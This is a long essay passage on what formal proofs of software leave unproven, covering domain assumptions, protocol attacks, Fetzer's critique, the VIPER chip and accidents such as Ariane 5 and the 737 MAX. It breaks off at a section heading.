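Jackson gives an example in which somebody finds a false assumption just by describing the people involved. A zoo charges two coins for admission at a turnstile. The obvious sequence is coin, coin, pass, repeated for each visitor, and a programmer might write software that enforces it. But a teacher with twenty children will stand at the slot and feed in forty coins as fast as possible while the children stream through. A developer who has had to write down how visitors behave is more likely to think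 of the teacher, even though no visitor appears in the software. Finding such cases depends on knowing the setting, and a logician is unlikely to know, for example, how tyres behave on a flooded runway. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of research on the subject, concludes that validating requirements depends heavily on such knowledge.

### When the assumptions are about an attacker

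In security, the most important part of K describes what an attacker can do. Cryptographers commonly assume that an attacker can read, block, alter and invent any message on the network, but cannot decrypt a message without the key. A proof about a protocol, the agreed sequence of messages between two parties, holds only against attackers who fit the description.

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that uses public-key encryption to let two people confirm each other's identity over an untrusted network. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed it in *A Logic of Authentication*, which introduced a formal logic for working out what each party is entitled to believe. They derived the beliefs that the protocol was meant to produce, but noted that it relied on the public keys being up to date and that their logic did not deal with untrustworthy participants.

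In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack by such a participant. If Alice starts an ordinary exchange with someone dishonest, that person can use her replies to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. The attacker doesn't break any encryption, and the earlier derivation contains no wrong step. The protocol was the same, but K no longer included the assumption that every participant was honest. Lowe allowed the attacker to be a registered user with his own keys. He repaired the protocol by adding a name to one of its messages. He used a model checker to search a small version of the repaired system for attacks, and argued by hand that the result extended to systems of any size.

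In 1983, six years before the formal analysis appeared, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao had described a stronger attacker like Lowe's, one who was a legitimate user of the network. As with the moon echoes at Thule, somebody in the field already knew of the exception, but the assumptions people relied on didn't account for it.

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, had a different type of flaw. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key resets counters whose values must never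 repeat under the same key. Once they repeat, an attacker may be able to decrypt some of the traffic.

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack violates none of the properties in the proof, since the key stays secret and the identities are right. But the proof's model didn't include when a device should install the key. Users require that nobody else can read their traffic. Deriving that from the theorem takes a further premise, that no device ever repeats a counter value under the same key. The handshake's proof neither established this premise nor listed it as an assumption. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a formal model of WPA2 that includes key installation and used it to prove that the corrected standard resists these attacks.

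This case also shows why security designers can't dismiss an exception just because it is rare. A key might be reinstalled by accident when a radio message is lost and the access point resends it. Suppose this happens once in every million handshakes. A network with a thousand handshakes a day would then see it about once in three years, and it would probably do no harm, because nobody would be waiting to exploit it. An attacker who can block messages can make it happen on the first day, when he chooses. Godfrey and colleagues advise designers to decide which assumptions to guard against by weighing how probable a failure is and how much harm it would do. That works for power cuts, but the probability of an attack depends on whether anyone would gain from causing the failure, and past frequencies are a poor guide to that.

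### Testing, monitoring and margins

Verification researchers can reply that an explicit assumption is much better than a hidden one, because people can act on it. Jackson, who doubts that K is ever complete, agrees. He wants tools to accept descriptions of the environment as well as programs, and to identify which assumptions a proof used. For the machine tool, a prover might report that it treated the two motors as independent, and list the combined states most likely to cause trouble. An engineer would then check those states on the real machine.

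Some assumptions are easy to test. The slides by Godfrey and colleagues include the assumption that a lift's doors take 2,250 milliseconds to close, which anybody with a stopwatch can check, though worn doors may be slower in five years. Testing works less well for a generalisation like Kb. Airliners land on wet runways thousands of times, but the Warsaw landing combined a wet runway with excess speed, a tailwind, worn tyres and a bank to one side, and a tester would have had to think of that combination. Kb is at least precise enough that an engineer could have asked when an aircraft might be on the runway with less than 12.6 tonnes on its main wheels, and calculated the answer from the lift of the wings before any accident.

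Designers can also make the system check its assumptions while it runs. In Jackson's example of a hotel lift, one component provides the service and relies on assumptions such as that the car moves when the motor is on. A separate safety component doesn't rely on those assumptions. It checks for signs that the motor has burned out or a floor sensor has stuck, and takes over if it finds any. Jackson insists that the safety component must not depend in any way on the service component. The safety component still has its own K, which includes the assumptions that the emergency brake works and that the component can recognise a fault. But these differ from the service component's assumptions, so an accident now requires one from each set to fail at about the same time. This reasoning is weaker against an attacker, who can try to deceive the safety component as well.

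People can act as monitors too. After Warsaw, the Main Commission recommended studying an emergency control that would let pilots use the spoilers and reversers even when the automatic conditions weren't met. Such a control would have removed the dependence on Kb, but showing that the reversers stay locked in flight would then have required assuming both Ka and that no pilot used the control in the air.

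A safety margin can weaken the assumptions a proof needs. If the designers of the railway crossing start lowering the gate when a train is 400 metres away instead of 200, the same deduction requires trains to be slower than 144 km/h, not 72. The designers are still assuming a speed limit, but one that trains are much more likely to stay under. However, drivers also wait longer at the gate, and a long enough wait may tempt some of them to drive around it, which would make a different assumption false.

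Leyman calculated that the A320's spoiler logic would work at approach speeds up to 23 knots above normal. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left 3. Leyman thought that was too little in winds that might reach 30 knots. The crew at Warsaw ended up 29 knots above normal. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa began recommending less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus added logic to reduce lift partially as soon as the aircraft touches down. Both measures put more weight on the wheels sooner, which makes Kb true in more landings.

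A safety margin can protect against errors in assumptions about quantities, including some in security. Cryptographers choose keys far longer than any known computer could guess, so they don't need to know exactly how fast an attacker's computers are. A margin would not have helped against Lowe's attack, because the protocol failed as soon as a single participant was dishonest. The designers had to change the protocol so that its proof no longer assumed every participant was honest.

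## From the program text to the running machine

Zave and Jackson's deduction begins with S, a statement about how the machine behaves, but a program proof is about the program's text. Getting from the text to S requires the further premise that a physical computer executes the program as written. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that no proof can supply this premise, and concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof is "not even a theoretical possibility". His article started an angry dispute in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

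### Fetzer's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it from definitions alone.
2. A program that runs is a different kind of thing. Once somebody has loaded it into a computer, it makes the machine pass through a series of physical states. Fetzer calls it a causal model of the algorithm.
3. We learn how physical machines behave from experience, and experience never gives certainty.
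4. A proof is therefore conclusive only about abstract objects, which Fetzer calls absolute verification. A proof about a physical machine gives only relative verification, because it depends on premises about the machine that need evidence.
5. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

Suppose a wire breaks in a computer's subtraction circuit, so that the lowest binary digit of every result is 0. When the division program divides 17 by 5, r should take the values 17, 12, 7 and 2. On this machine it takes the values 17, 12, 6 and 0. The program stops with q = 3 and r = 0, but 0 + 5 × 3 is 15, not 17. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises, that r := r − y subtracts y from r, is false for this machine.

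Smith's objection was different. *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a 1989 draft by the computer scientist John McCarthy, gives an example that separates the two. A program controls landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for instance by requiring it to clear a pilot to land only after the previous aircraft has left the runway. Another requires that the aircraft land safely. The second depends on pilots and radios, so it needs the kind of domain assumptions Jackson wrote about. McCarthy thought that whether the program meets the first specification was "purely a mathematical question".

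Fetzer would deny even that, if the question is what a particular computer will transmit tomorrow. Correcting the specification or describing the pilots better would not meet his objection, and a computer that never broke down would not meet Smith's.

### The replies

In March 1989, ten verification researchers replied to Fetzer's article in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989). They called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for publishing it. The editor in chief answered that four reviewers had read the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision. The researchers mainly argued that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. They said he had cited nobody who claimed that a proof gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that many papers had carefully stated the limits of proofs. They added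 that he seemed unaware of work applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware.

Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare and Dijkstra. Hoare had written in 1969 that "all the consequences" of executing a program can be deduced from its text. But he had also written that the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in a verified system, which is close to Fetzer's own conclusion. People on both sides quoted him carelessly. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise quoted the first remark without its qualification, "in any given environment", and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to correct him. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, so the missing words did not settle what Hoare had meant.

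Critics who say Fetzer attacks a straw man accept his conclusion but deny that anyone needed to be told it. The point about compilers and hardware is more useful because it shows that verifiers can prove some of what they would otherwise assume. If they prove a compiler correct, they need a premise about the processor instead of one about the compiler. Eventually they need a premise about a physical device rather than a text, and Fetzer's third step applies there.

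William Bevier and two colleagues argued in another letter that the gap between the description and the machine becomes too small to matter once the description reaches the level of logic gates. They wrote that denying any relation between a physical AND gate and the logical function AND would mean denying that mathematics can model anything physical. They described the aim of verification as making highly accurate predictions. Barwise noticed that this makes verification a physical science and gives up Hoare's claim that it is deduction.

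Barwise, a logician, thought both sides were confused about a distinction they each half accepted. He called the confusion the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Smith draws the same distinction between model and world. Barwise added that there is usually no way to prove the two fit. This is true of every use of mathematics in science, and Barwise thought models of computers were "in above average shape", since people design computers and know how they work. He expected much more trouble from models of users and of the places where computers operate.

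This seems the best of the replies. It does not refute Fetzer's conclusion about guarantees, but it removes any reason to be more pessimistic about programs than about bridges. It also turns a question of principle into one of degree, which needs evidence about how well the models fit. In his answer to Ardis and colleagues, Fetzer denied having said that verification was useless. He drew only the modest practical lesson that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

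Ladkin's mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019) offers a much shorter refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". The proof takes one step, so verification is possible. This refutes the bare statement that nobody can verify a program, but not Fetzer's claim that proofs do not guarantee performance. A broken computer meets this specification too, so meeting it guarantees nothing about how the machine will perform. Fetzer's argument applies again once the specification forbids something that a broken chip might do.

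Ladkin gave better advice in 1996, which was to prove that either the hardware has failed or the system satisfies P. That statement can be true of a physical machine, and useful, as long as "failed" covers every way the machine might depart from its description, but someone still has to find out how often the machine fails.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, compares the difficulty to the problem of induction. However often the sun has risen, that doesn't prove it will rise tomorrow. Physicists' theorems about planets are really about models of planets, but physicists still use them to make good predictions. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification lets us abandon testing completely.

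Hoare expected proof to replace testing. McCarthy's draft describes the goal of verification as eliminating tests on individual cases, although it also lists five ways a verified program could still go wrong. Paulson points out that testing doesn't fill the gap that proof leaves. A short drive tells an experienced motorist a lot about how a car will handle elsewhere, but a computer may pass every test and still fail on one particular input.

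The comparison with the sun slightly overstates how safely we can predict a computer's behavior, because induction from billions of sunrises is much safer than induction from a chip that went on sale last year. Knowing that all empirical knowledge is uncertain also doesn't help us decide whether a particular machine matches its description.

### What had been proved about VIPER

The ten researchers' short reading list included, as a current technical reference, a report by Avra Cohn of Cambridge on a microprocessor called VIPER. In it, Cohn cautions against careless use of the word "verification". By the time the researchers recommended the report, companies were advertising VIPER as a proven chip.

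The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses such as civil aircraft and nuclear power stations. The designers kept it simple so that people could verify it. It has no interrupts in the usual sense, and it halts when it detects an error. They described it at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to individual logic gates. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn (1989) explained how far she had got in verifying the upper levels. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed all four for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

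| Levels compared | What people did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each instruction; phases of carrying it out | Cohn completed a machine-checked proof | Any treatment of arithmetic, which both levels represent by the same unexamined expression |
| Effect of each instruction; registers, memory and arithmetic unit (the "block model") | Cohn derived what the block model does for every type of instruction | A proof that the results match the intended effects |
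| Block model; logic gates | RSRE simulated the circuits with more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and a check of the whole arithmetic unit |
| Logic gates; the chip | People tested actual chips | No proof is possible here |

The first proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps. It exposed errors in the descriptions. One error had the processor check the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. An RSRE designer had missed this in an earlier proof by hand. The chips didn't have the error, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn herself mistakenly swapped the names of two lines when she translated RSRE's diagram of the block model into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and noticed the swap only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

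Fetzer argues that the machine may be wrong even when the text is right. With VIPER, the chip was right but the text was faulty, which is also a problem because a proof about that text would have been no evidence about the chip.

A brochure from Charter Technologies, which marketed VIPER, promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. A registration form for an RSRE symposium made the same claim. Another company's advertisement claimed that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform". Cohn allowed that the claim about the chip might be only loose wording, but wrote that the claim about the design could be called false. Fetzer's argument rules out such a proof for any physical chip. A proof can cover a design, but nobody had proven that VIPER's gate-level design conformed. Ardis and colleagues, whose own reading list included VIPER, complained that Fetzer had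 cited nobody who claimed such a guarantee, but people were claiming one for that chip at the time.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although engineers had verified it in the ordinary engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checks. They also found that the specification leaves out what happens when someone resets the processor or the memory fails to respond, both of which matter for safety. It also doesn't connect the processor's 32-bit patterns with positive and negative numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a VIPER program adds two integers correctly. Brock and Hunt contrasted VIPER with the FM8502, a processor Hunt had worked on. Its verifiers used a single logic from the gates up to a high-level programming language, and a machine checked every step, so the proofs VIPER lacked were feasible at the time.

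In his foreword to their report, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded that, "as Fetzer and others have pointed out", it isn't strictly justified to claim a proof of any physical device. His team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right. A later version of the chip can run in pairs, and both chips halt if their results differ.

Suppose two chips of the same design each have a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both break down in the same hour is one in a trillion. But any mistake in the design is present in both chips, so they may agree on the wrong answer. This is a good reason to use proofs, which can find design mistakes, as well as duplicate chips, which can catch breakdowns.

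The dispute reached Parliament and the courts. Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, records that in May 1991 a defence minister said theoreticians were debating how far VIPER was "proved". He added that nobody had found an error in the design and that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used it. He declined to say more because of "current legal proceedings". Charter had sued over the ministry's claims about VIPER. Hansard's *Charter Technologies liquidation* shows that the company soon had liquidators, and the case ended without a ruling on what a seller may call proven.

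MacKenzie (1991) argues in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy involved a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. There was some such disagreement, but RSRE's claim about the gates failed even if proof includes exhaustive simulation. Simulating every possible input to a finite circuit is as conclusive as any deduction, so RSRE could fairly have called that a proof, but it had not shown that its patterns covered every input. In August 1989 RSRE repeated the check on the later version with a better method. Kershaw reports that this confirmed everything except the circuits that compare the two chips.

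### Whole numbers that wrap round

A machine can work exactly as its makers intended and still differ from the model in the proof. Binary search, a standard way to find a value in a sorted list, is a good example. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half of the list that can't contain the value, and repeats. It stores the ends of the remaining part as two positions, low and high, and computes

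mid := (low + high) / 2

rounding down if necessary. The proof requires mid to lie between low and high, and for ideal whole numbers it always does.

A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In Java and many other languages, a larger sum wraps round, which means that the computer in effect subtracts 2³². If low is 1,000,000,000 and high is 1,500,000,000, the sum should be 2,500,000,000, but the computer gets

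2,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,794,967,296

Half of that is −897,483,648. No list has an item at that position, so the program crashes or reads memory that it shouldn't.

The specification was right and every step of the proof was sound, but the proof assumed integers of unlimited size, and the computer's integers have a maximum. Testers were unlikely to notice, because the sum can't overflow unless the list has more than 2³⁰ items, about 1.07 billion. For an introduction to verification, Barwise referred readers to a chapter of Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* that develops a binary search containing this sum. Java's standard library had the same error for about nine years before Joshua Bloch, who wrote the code, publicised it in 2006.

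A proof can catch this error, unlike a broken wire. If the verifier models 32-bit numbers, the proof must show that low + high stays within the limit, and nobody can prove that it does. The programmer can instead write low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1,000,000,000 + 250,000,000.

People who verify programs still often treat integers as if they had no size limit. Hähnle explained in *Program and Code* (2022) that most verification tools offer this option because arithmetic that wraps round is surprisingly hard to specify, even though the option is generally incorrect. In signed 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 2 × 2³⁰ is −2³¹. The usual justification is that people intend a multiplication procedure only for inputs where it behaves like ordinary multiplication. That is reasonable if somebody checks that the inputs stay in that range.

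Hähnle answers Fetzer by distinguishing a "program", which is a mathematical object, from the "code" that executes. Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code but, in Hähnle's view, wrongly inferred that nobody can verify programs. Hähnle adds that a program has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen a model that suits its application, such as one with ideal or 32-bit numbers. He accepts that Fetzer's criticism applies until someone makes that choice.

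### The trusted computing base

In formal verification, the trusted computing base is everything a proof relies on but does not check. McCarthy's list of what could still go wrong with a verified program covers most of it: the machine may fail, its manual may describe it incorrectly, and the compiler or the proof checker may be faulty. His fifth item was that the specification might not describe what the customer wanted.

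Verifying one of these components means trusting others instead. A verified compiler no longer has to be trusted, but its proof relies on a proof checker and a description of the processor. With proof checkers this could go on forever, since one can always ask who verified the verifier. McCarthy answered that a checker is a single program that many people use, so they can examine it with great care. One can also have it check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted that this isn't conclusive, but thought a bug was unlikely to be the particular kind that makes the checker accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Cohn, whose proofs about the block model ran to several million steps, reported a proposal that people at one site write out their proofs in an agreed format, so that people elsewhere could check them with different software.

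Csmith found errors in every compiler it tested, although those in CompCert were in the unverified parts. Hähnle thinks the tools that turn a program into running code introduce very few errors, if any, but that seems optimistic for ordinary compilers given these results.

seL4's developers publish a list of what their proofs assume about the machine and the unverified code. The main items are:

- The small amount of assembly code in the kernel is right.
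- The boot code leaves the kernel in the starting state that the proofs describe.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its tables for translating memory addresses.
- No untrusted device can write directly to memory.
- The hardware otherwise works as described.

If one of these assumptions is false, the kernel may do something that the theorem rules out. The proof that one application can't learn another's secrets through the kernel (confidentiality) also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. The developers say openly that the model doesn't, because it leaves out time.

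A program can leak a secret through timing because of the processor's cache, a small memory that holds recently used data. Reading from the cache takes perhaps a few billionths of a second, and reading from main memory perhaps a hundred. Suppose a program uses one of two blocks of memory, depending on whether a digit of a secret key is 0 or 1. Loading the block pushes some of another program's data out of the cache. The other program times its own reads, and the one that has become slow reveals the digit, even though that program has read only what it was allowed to read. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use this sort of timing to extract secrets from many common processors.

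During a timing attack, the kernel can do exactly what its functional specification requires, because that specification doesn't cover how long anything takes. The functional correctness theorem therefore remains true of the machine while the secret leaks. A broken wire makes the machine depart from the behavior a theorem predicts, and engineers can look for such departures, but they won't find a timing leak that way.

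Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's verifiers, told Paulson that the team still runs tests to check that the interface is what they intended. They also test the code that the proofs assume is correct, the unverified configurations, performance and other timing properties, and how the kernel works with various libraries. Most of these tests cover things that the proofs leave out.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

An experiment from April 2026 tested the boundary of a trusted computing base. AI agents had written lean-zip, an implementation of the widely used zlib compression library, and verified it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data shorter than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual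 or malformed inputs.

The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent running the experiment would not know that anyone had verified the code and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which made 105,823,818 executions, and used tools that detect misuse of memory. It found no memory errors in the application code written in Lean. It did find two faults elsewhere:

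| Where the fault was | What went wrong | Why no proof covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program | For an extreme request, the calculation of how much memory to set aside wrapped round, so the program could write past the end of a block that was much too small | Proofs about Lean programs take the runtime as given |
| The part of lean-zip that reads archive files | It believed a size stated in the file without checking it, ran out of memory and crashed | Nobody had proved any theorem about it |

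The runtime bug was the same kind as the one in binary search. When the post appeared, it affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval. The crash is less serious, and the ordinary unzip program avoids it by checking the stated size against the actual file.

The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it is probably better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the theorems about lean-zip. Lean's type system prevents many of the errors that the fuzzers test for, and a program with no theorems would get much of that protection. The memory-checking tools would also not detect a case where lean-zip decompressed a file into the wrong text without crashing, which the main theorem rules out.

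The tester had at first described all the code left in the stripped-down version as verified, although the archive reader was not. Even someone who had studied the project closely enough to attack it could misjudge which parts the proofs covered.

The post also claims that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct, which is too broad. The compression theorem is about mathematical functions, and a checker written in another language could confirm its proof without using Lean's runtime. But the runtime does have to be correct for the compiled program to behave like those functions.

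## Accidents in which the software met its specification

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has studied accidents with computer-controlled systems for about 40 years. In a 2020 column, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, she wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She had seen hundreds of them, and none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. She concluded that formal verification would have prevented none of them, because it can show "only the consistency of two formal models". Unlike Smith's 1985 argument, which rests on what a proof is, her claim rests on accidents, so readers can compare it with the official reports.

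She also thinks it is a mistake to call software safe or unsafe by itself. A program only produces bits, and the harm depends on what engineers have connected it to. A gun can be equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, including the people who operate, manage and regulate it. In her view, accidents most often happen when a human or computer controller has an incorrect model of the process it controls and gives a command that would suit a different state.

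### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence started. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two identical units that measured the rocket's motion. The units ran software that engineers had reused, almost unchanged, from Ariane 4.

Each unit ran a routine for aligning its sensors before launch. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 in early flight, so the number was too big and the conversion caused an error. The specification required a unit to report any error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first, and the active unit followed within a fraction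 of a second. The main computer then treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The routine had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that engineers could resume an interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on realignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature. The routine would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after it caused the failure.

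So the units shut down as specified, and the board says their supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification. But "met its specification" describes the shutdown better than the overflow. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, the board blamed both specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann (1996) rejected both labels in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. In *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure*, he blamed how engineers captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment, and how they designed and sized the onboard computing system.

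A proof that the units shut down after every error would have been possible, but it would not have helped. Proving that no error can occur would have been more useful, because the verifier would have needed an assumption about horizontal velocity to show that the number never exceeds 32,767. Somebody could then have compared that assumption with the new trajectory.

Engineers had already found seven variables at risk of such an error. They protected four but left three unprotected, including this one, because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they were trying to keep the processor's workload below 80%. The source code didn't refer to any justification for this decision, and the board thought the volume of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers. A proof would have made the assumption harder to lose track of, but someone would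 still have had to reread it before reusing the software.

A test could have found the fault even if nobody suspected that variable. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board says that feeding a unit simulated signals for the predicted flight would have exposed it. The board also reports that the project had planned to include the units' real electronics and software in its full flight simulations, but dropped the plan in 1992. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends running such simulations before every mission and not letting any sensor stop sending its best estimate.

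### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999 but sent no data during its descent or afterwards, so investigators could only establish a probable cause of its loss. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, describes how the software could have shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Each of the three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the surface. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The system-level requirements had three parts:

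1. Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere, but do not use the data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40).
2. Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that appears to have failed.
3. Treat two consecutive signals from one sensor as a touchdown.

When engineers copied these into the software specification, they left out the clause about altitude.

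The legs unfold at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt makes the sensors give a false signal, usually for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more covers two readings, which was enough for the program to set a variable recording that the leg had touched down. No later instruction cleared it. At 40 metres the program checked whether the sensor was stuck on, but the false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed. The program then enabled engine shutdown and, because the variable was still true, would have stopped the engines at once. The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22. In each of two tests with the lander built for a 2001 mission, at least one leg gave a signal longer than 20 milliseconds.

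The software may well have met the software specification, but whether it met the system requirements depends on what "use" means. The program would satisfy the missing clause if a verifier had formalised it as "the engines never shut down above 40 metres", but violate it if the verifier had written "only readings taken below 40 metres can affect the shutdown". A failed proof of the second version would have exposed the problem with the stored signal. The clause was meant to protect against failed sensors and possible false signals, but that purpose was not written down.

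Official accounts describe the mistake differently. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* says the software was meant to ignore early signals, but programmers had not implemented it properly. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, a summary of a separate inquiry, says there was no software requirement to clear false signals, but that the underlying cause was inadequate software design and system testing. Engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly for the system test because of a design error, and they didn't repeat the test with the right wiring.

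The 2001 project fixed the fault by adding a single line that resets the variable on every pass. A proof would have been more likely to find this fault than Ariane's, because the information was already in an official document and was lost between that text and another. The requirement to read the sensors early came from experience on other missions, where sudden changes in processor load had caused problems.

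### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines, mounted further forward, made it handle differently from earlier 737s when the nose was high.

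When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees to lower the nose. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. MCAS took the angle from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian flight, it jumped to about 75 degrees while the other sensor read about 15. In both cases, the software issued the nose-down commands that its design required for those inputs.

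Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, with a limit of 0.6 degrees and a second condition based on acceleration. When engineers extended it to low speeds, they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second condition. As with Ariane, engineers took a design that had been reasonable in one part of the flight envelope and used it in another. Lean Essays (2019), a blog on software development, asks whether a typical team would have investigated enough to discover that such a correction depended on a single sensor. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) quotes a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer did ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

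Boeing accepted the risk because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with the vibrating control column or the speed and altitude warnings that a real fault also set off. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which Zave and Jackson would call domain assumptions, were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

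Formal verification would have shown that the code followed its rule for moving the stabiliser. An attempt to prove that no single faulty sensor could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees would have failed immediately, but Boeing already knew that one could. The requirement was missing because people had judged it unnecessary, and they could not have used a prover to find out how pilots would react.

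This is the clearest of the three cases of software doing what its detailed design required, but MCAS still interacted objectionably with the piloting of the aircraft and interfered with recovery from a dive. According to the House committee, Boeing's own higher-level requirements prohibited both. The aircraft's display software plainly missed its specification. Boeing had required a standard alert for when the two sensors disagree, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing acknowledged this in 2019 and maintained that the alert was not necessary for safe flight. Trying to prove that the software met this requirement would have exposed the error, though it's unclear whether the alert would have saved either aircraft.

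The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### Blaming the requirements afterwards

All three accidents support Leveson up to a point, but her general claim is hard to test, because after an accident one can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it and then call the original requirements incomplete. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, call this hindsight bias and warn against using requirements failure as a "catch-all" cause.

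They cite two surveys of bug reports. One attributed 24% of more than 1,000 reports to requirements, and the other only 8% of more than 16,000. They think the difference comes from the classification schemes, since the first survey used nine categories and the second used several dozen.

The paper's main example is an airliner that lost power in one engine after taking off from Launceston, Tasmania, in 2002. The engine's controller had two channels for safety, and both had shut down. Bits had flipped in an unused part of one channel's memory, and solder joints had cracked on the other as the circuit board heated and cooled. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack and were vulnerable to the same cracks. An analyst could call the first failure a requirements error, because the programmers had assumed the memory would keep its values, but would miss this shared weakness by stopping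 there. None of the official recommendations dealt with requirements engineering.

The Therac-25 accidents, which Leveson investigated with Clark Turner, also test her claim. The radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One overdose happened because a one-byte counter wrapped round to 0 on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a check on the machine's position. That looks like an ordinary coding error, and trying to prove that the beam never starts without the check would have exposed it. Leveson could reply that the system's requirements were unsafe too, because the designers should have kept the independent hardware interlocks of an earlier model. She would be right, but by that standard hardly any coding error could count against her claim, because careful enough design can protect people from most of them.

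The weaker claim, that proving the code against its existing specification would not have prevented most of these accidents, seems well supported. Hoare similarly admitted in 1996 that he and other researchers had expected formal methods to solve the problems of large, safety-critical programs, but that the failures had nearly always come from inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management.

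### Deriving requirements from hazards

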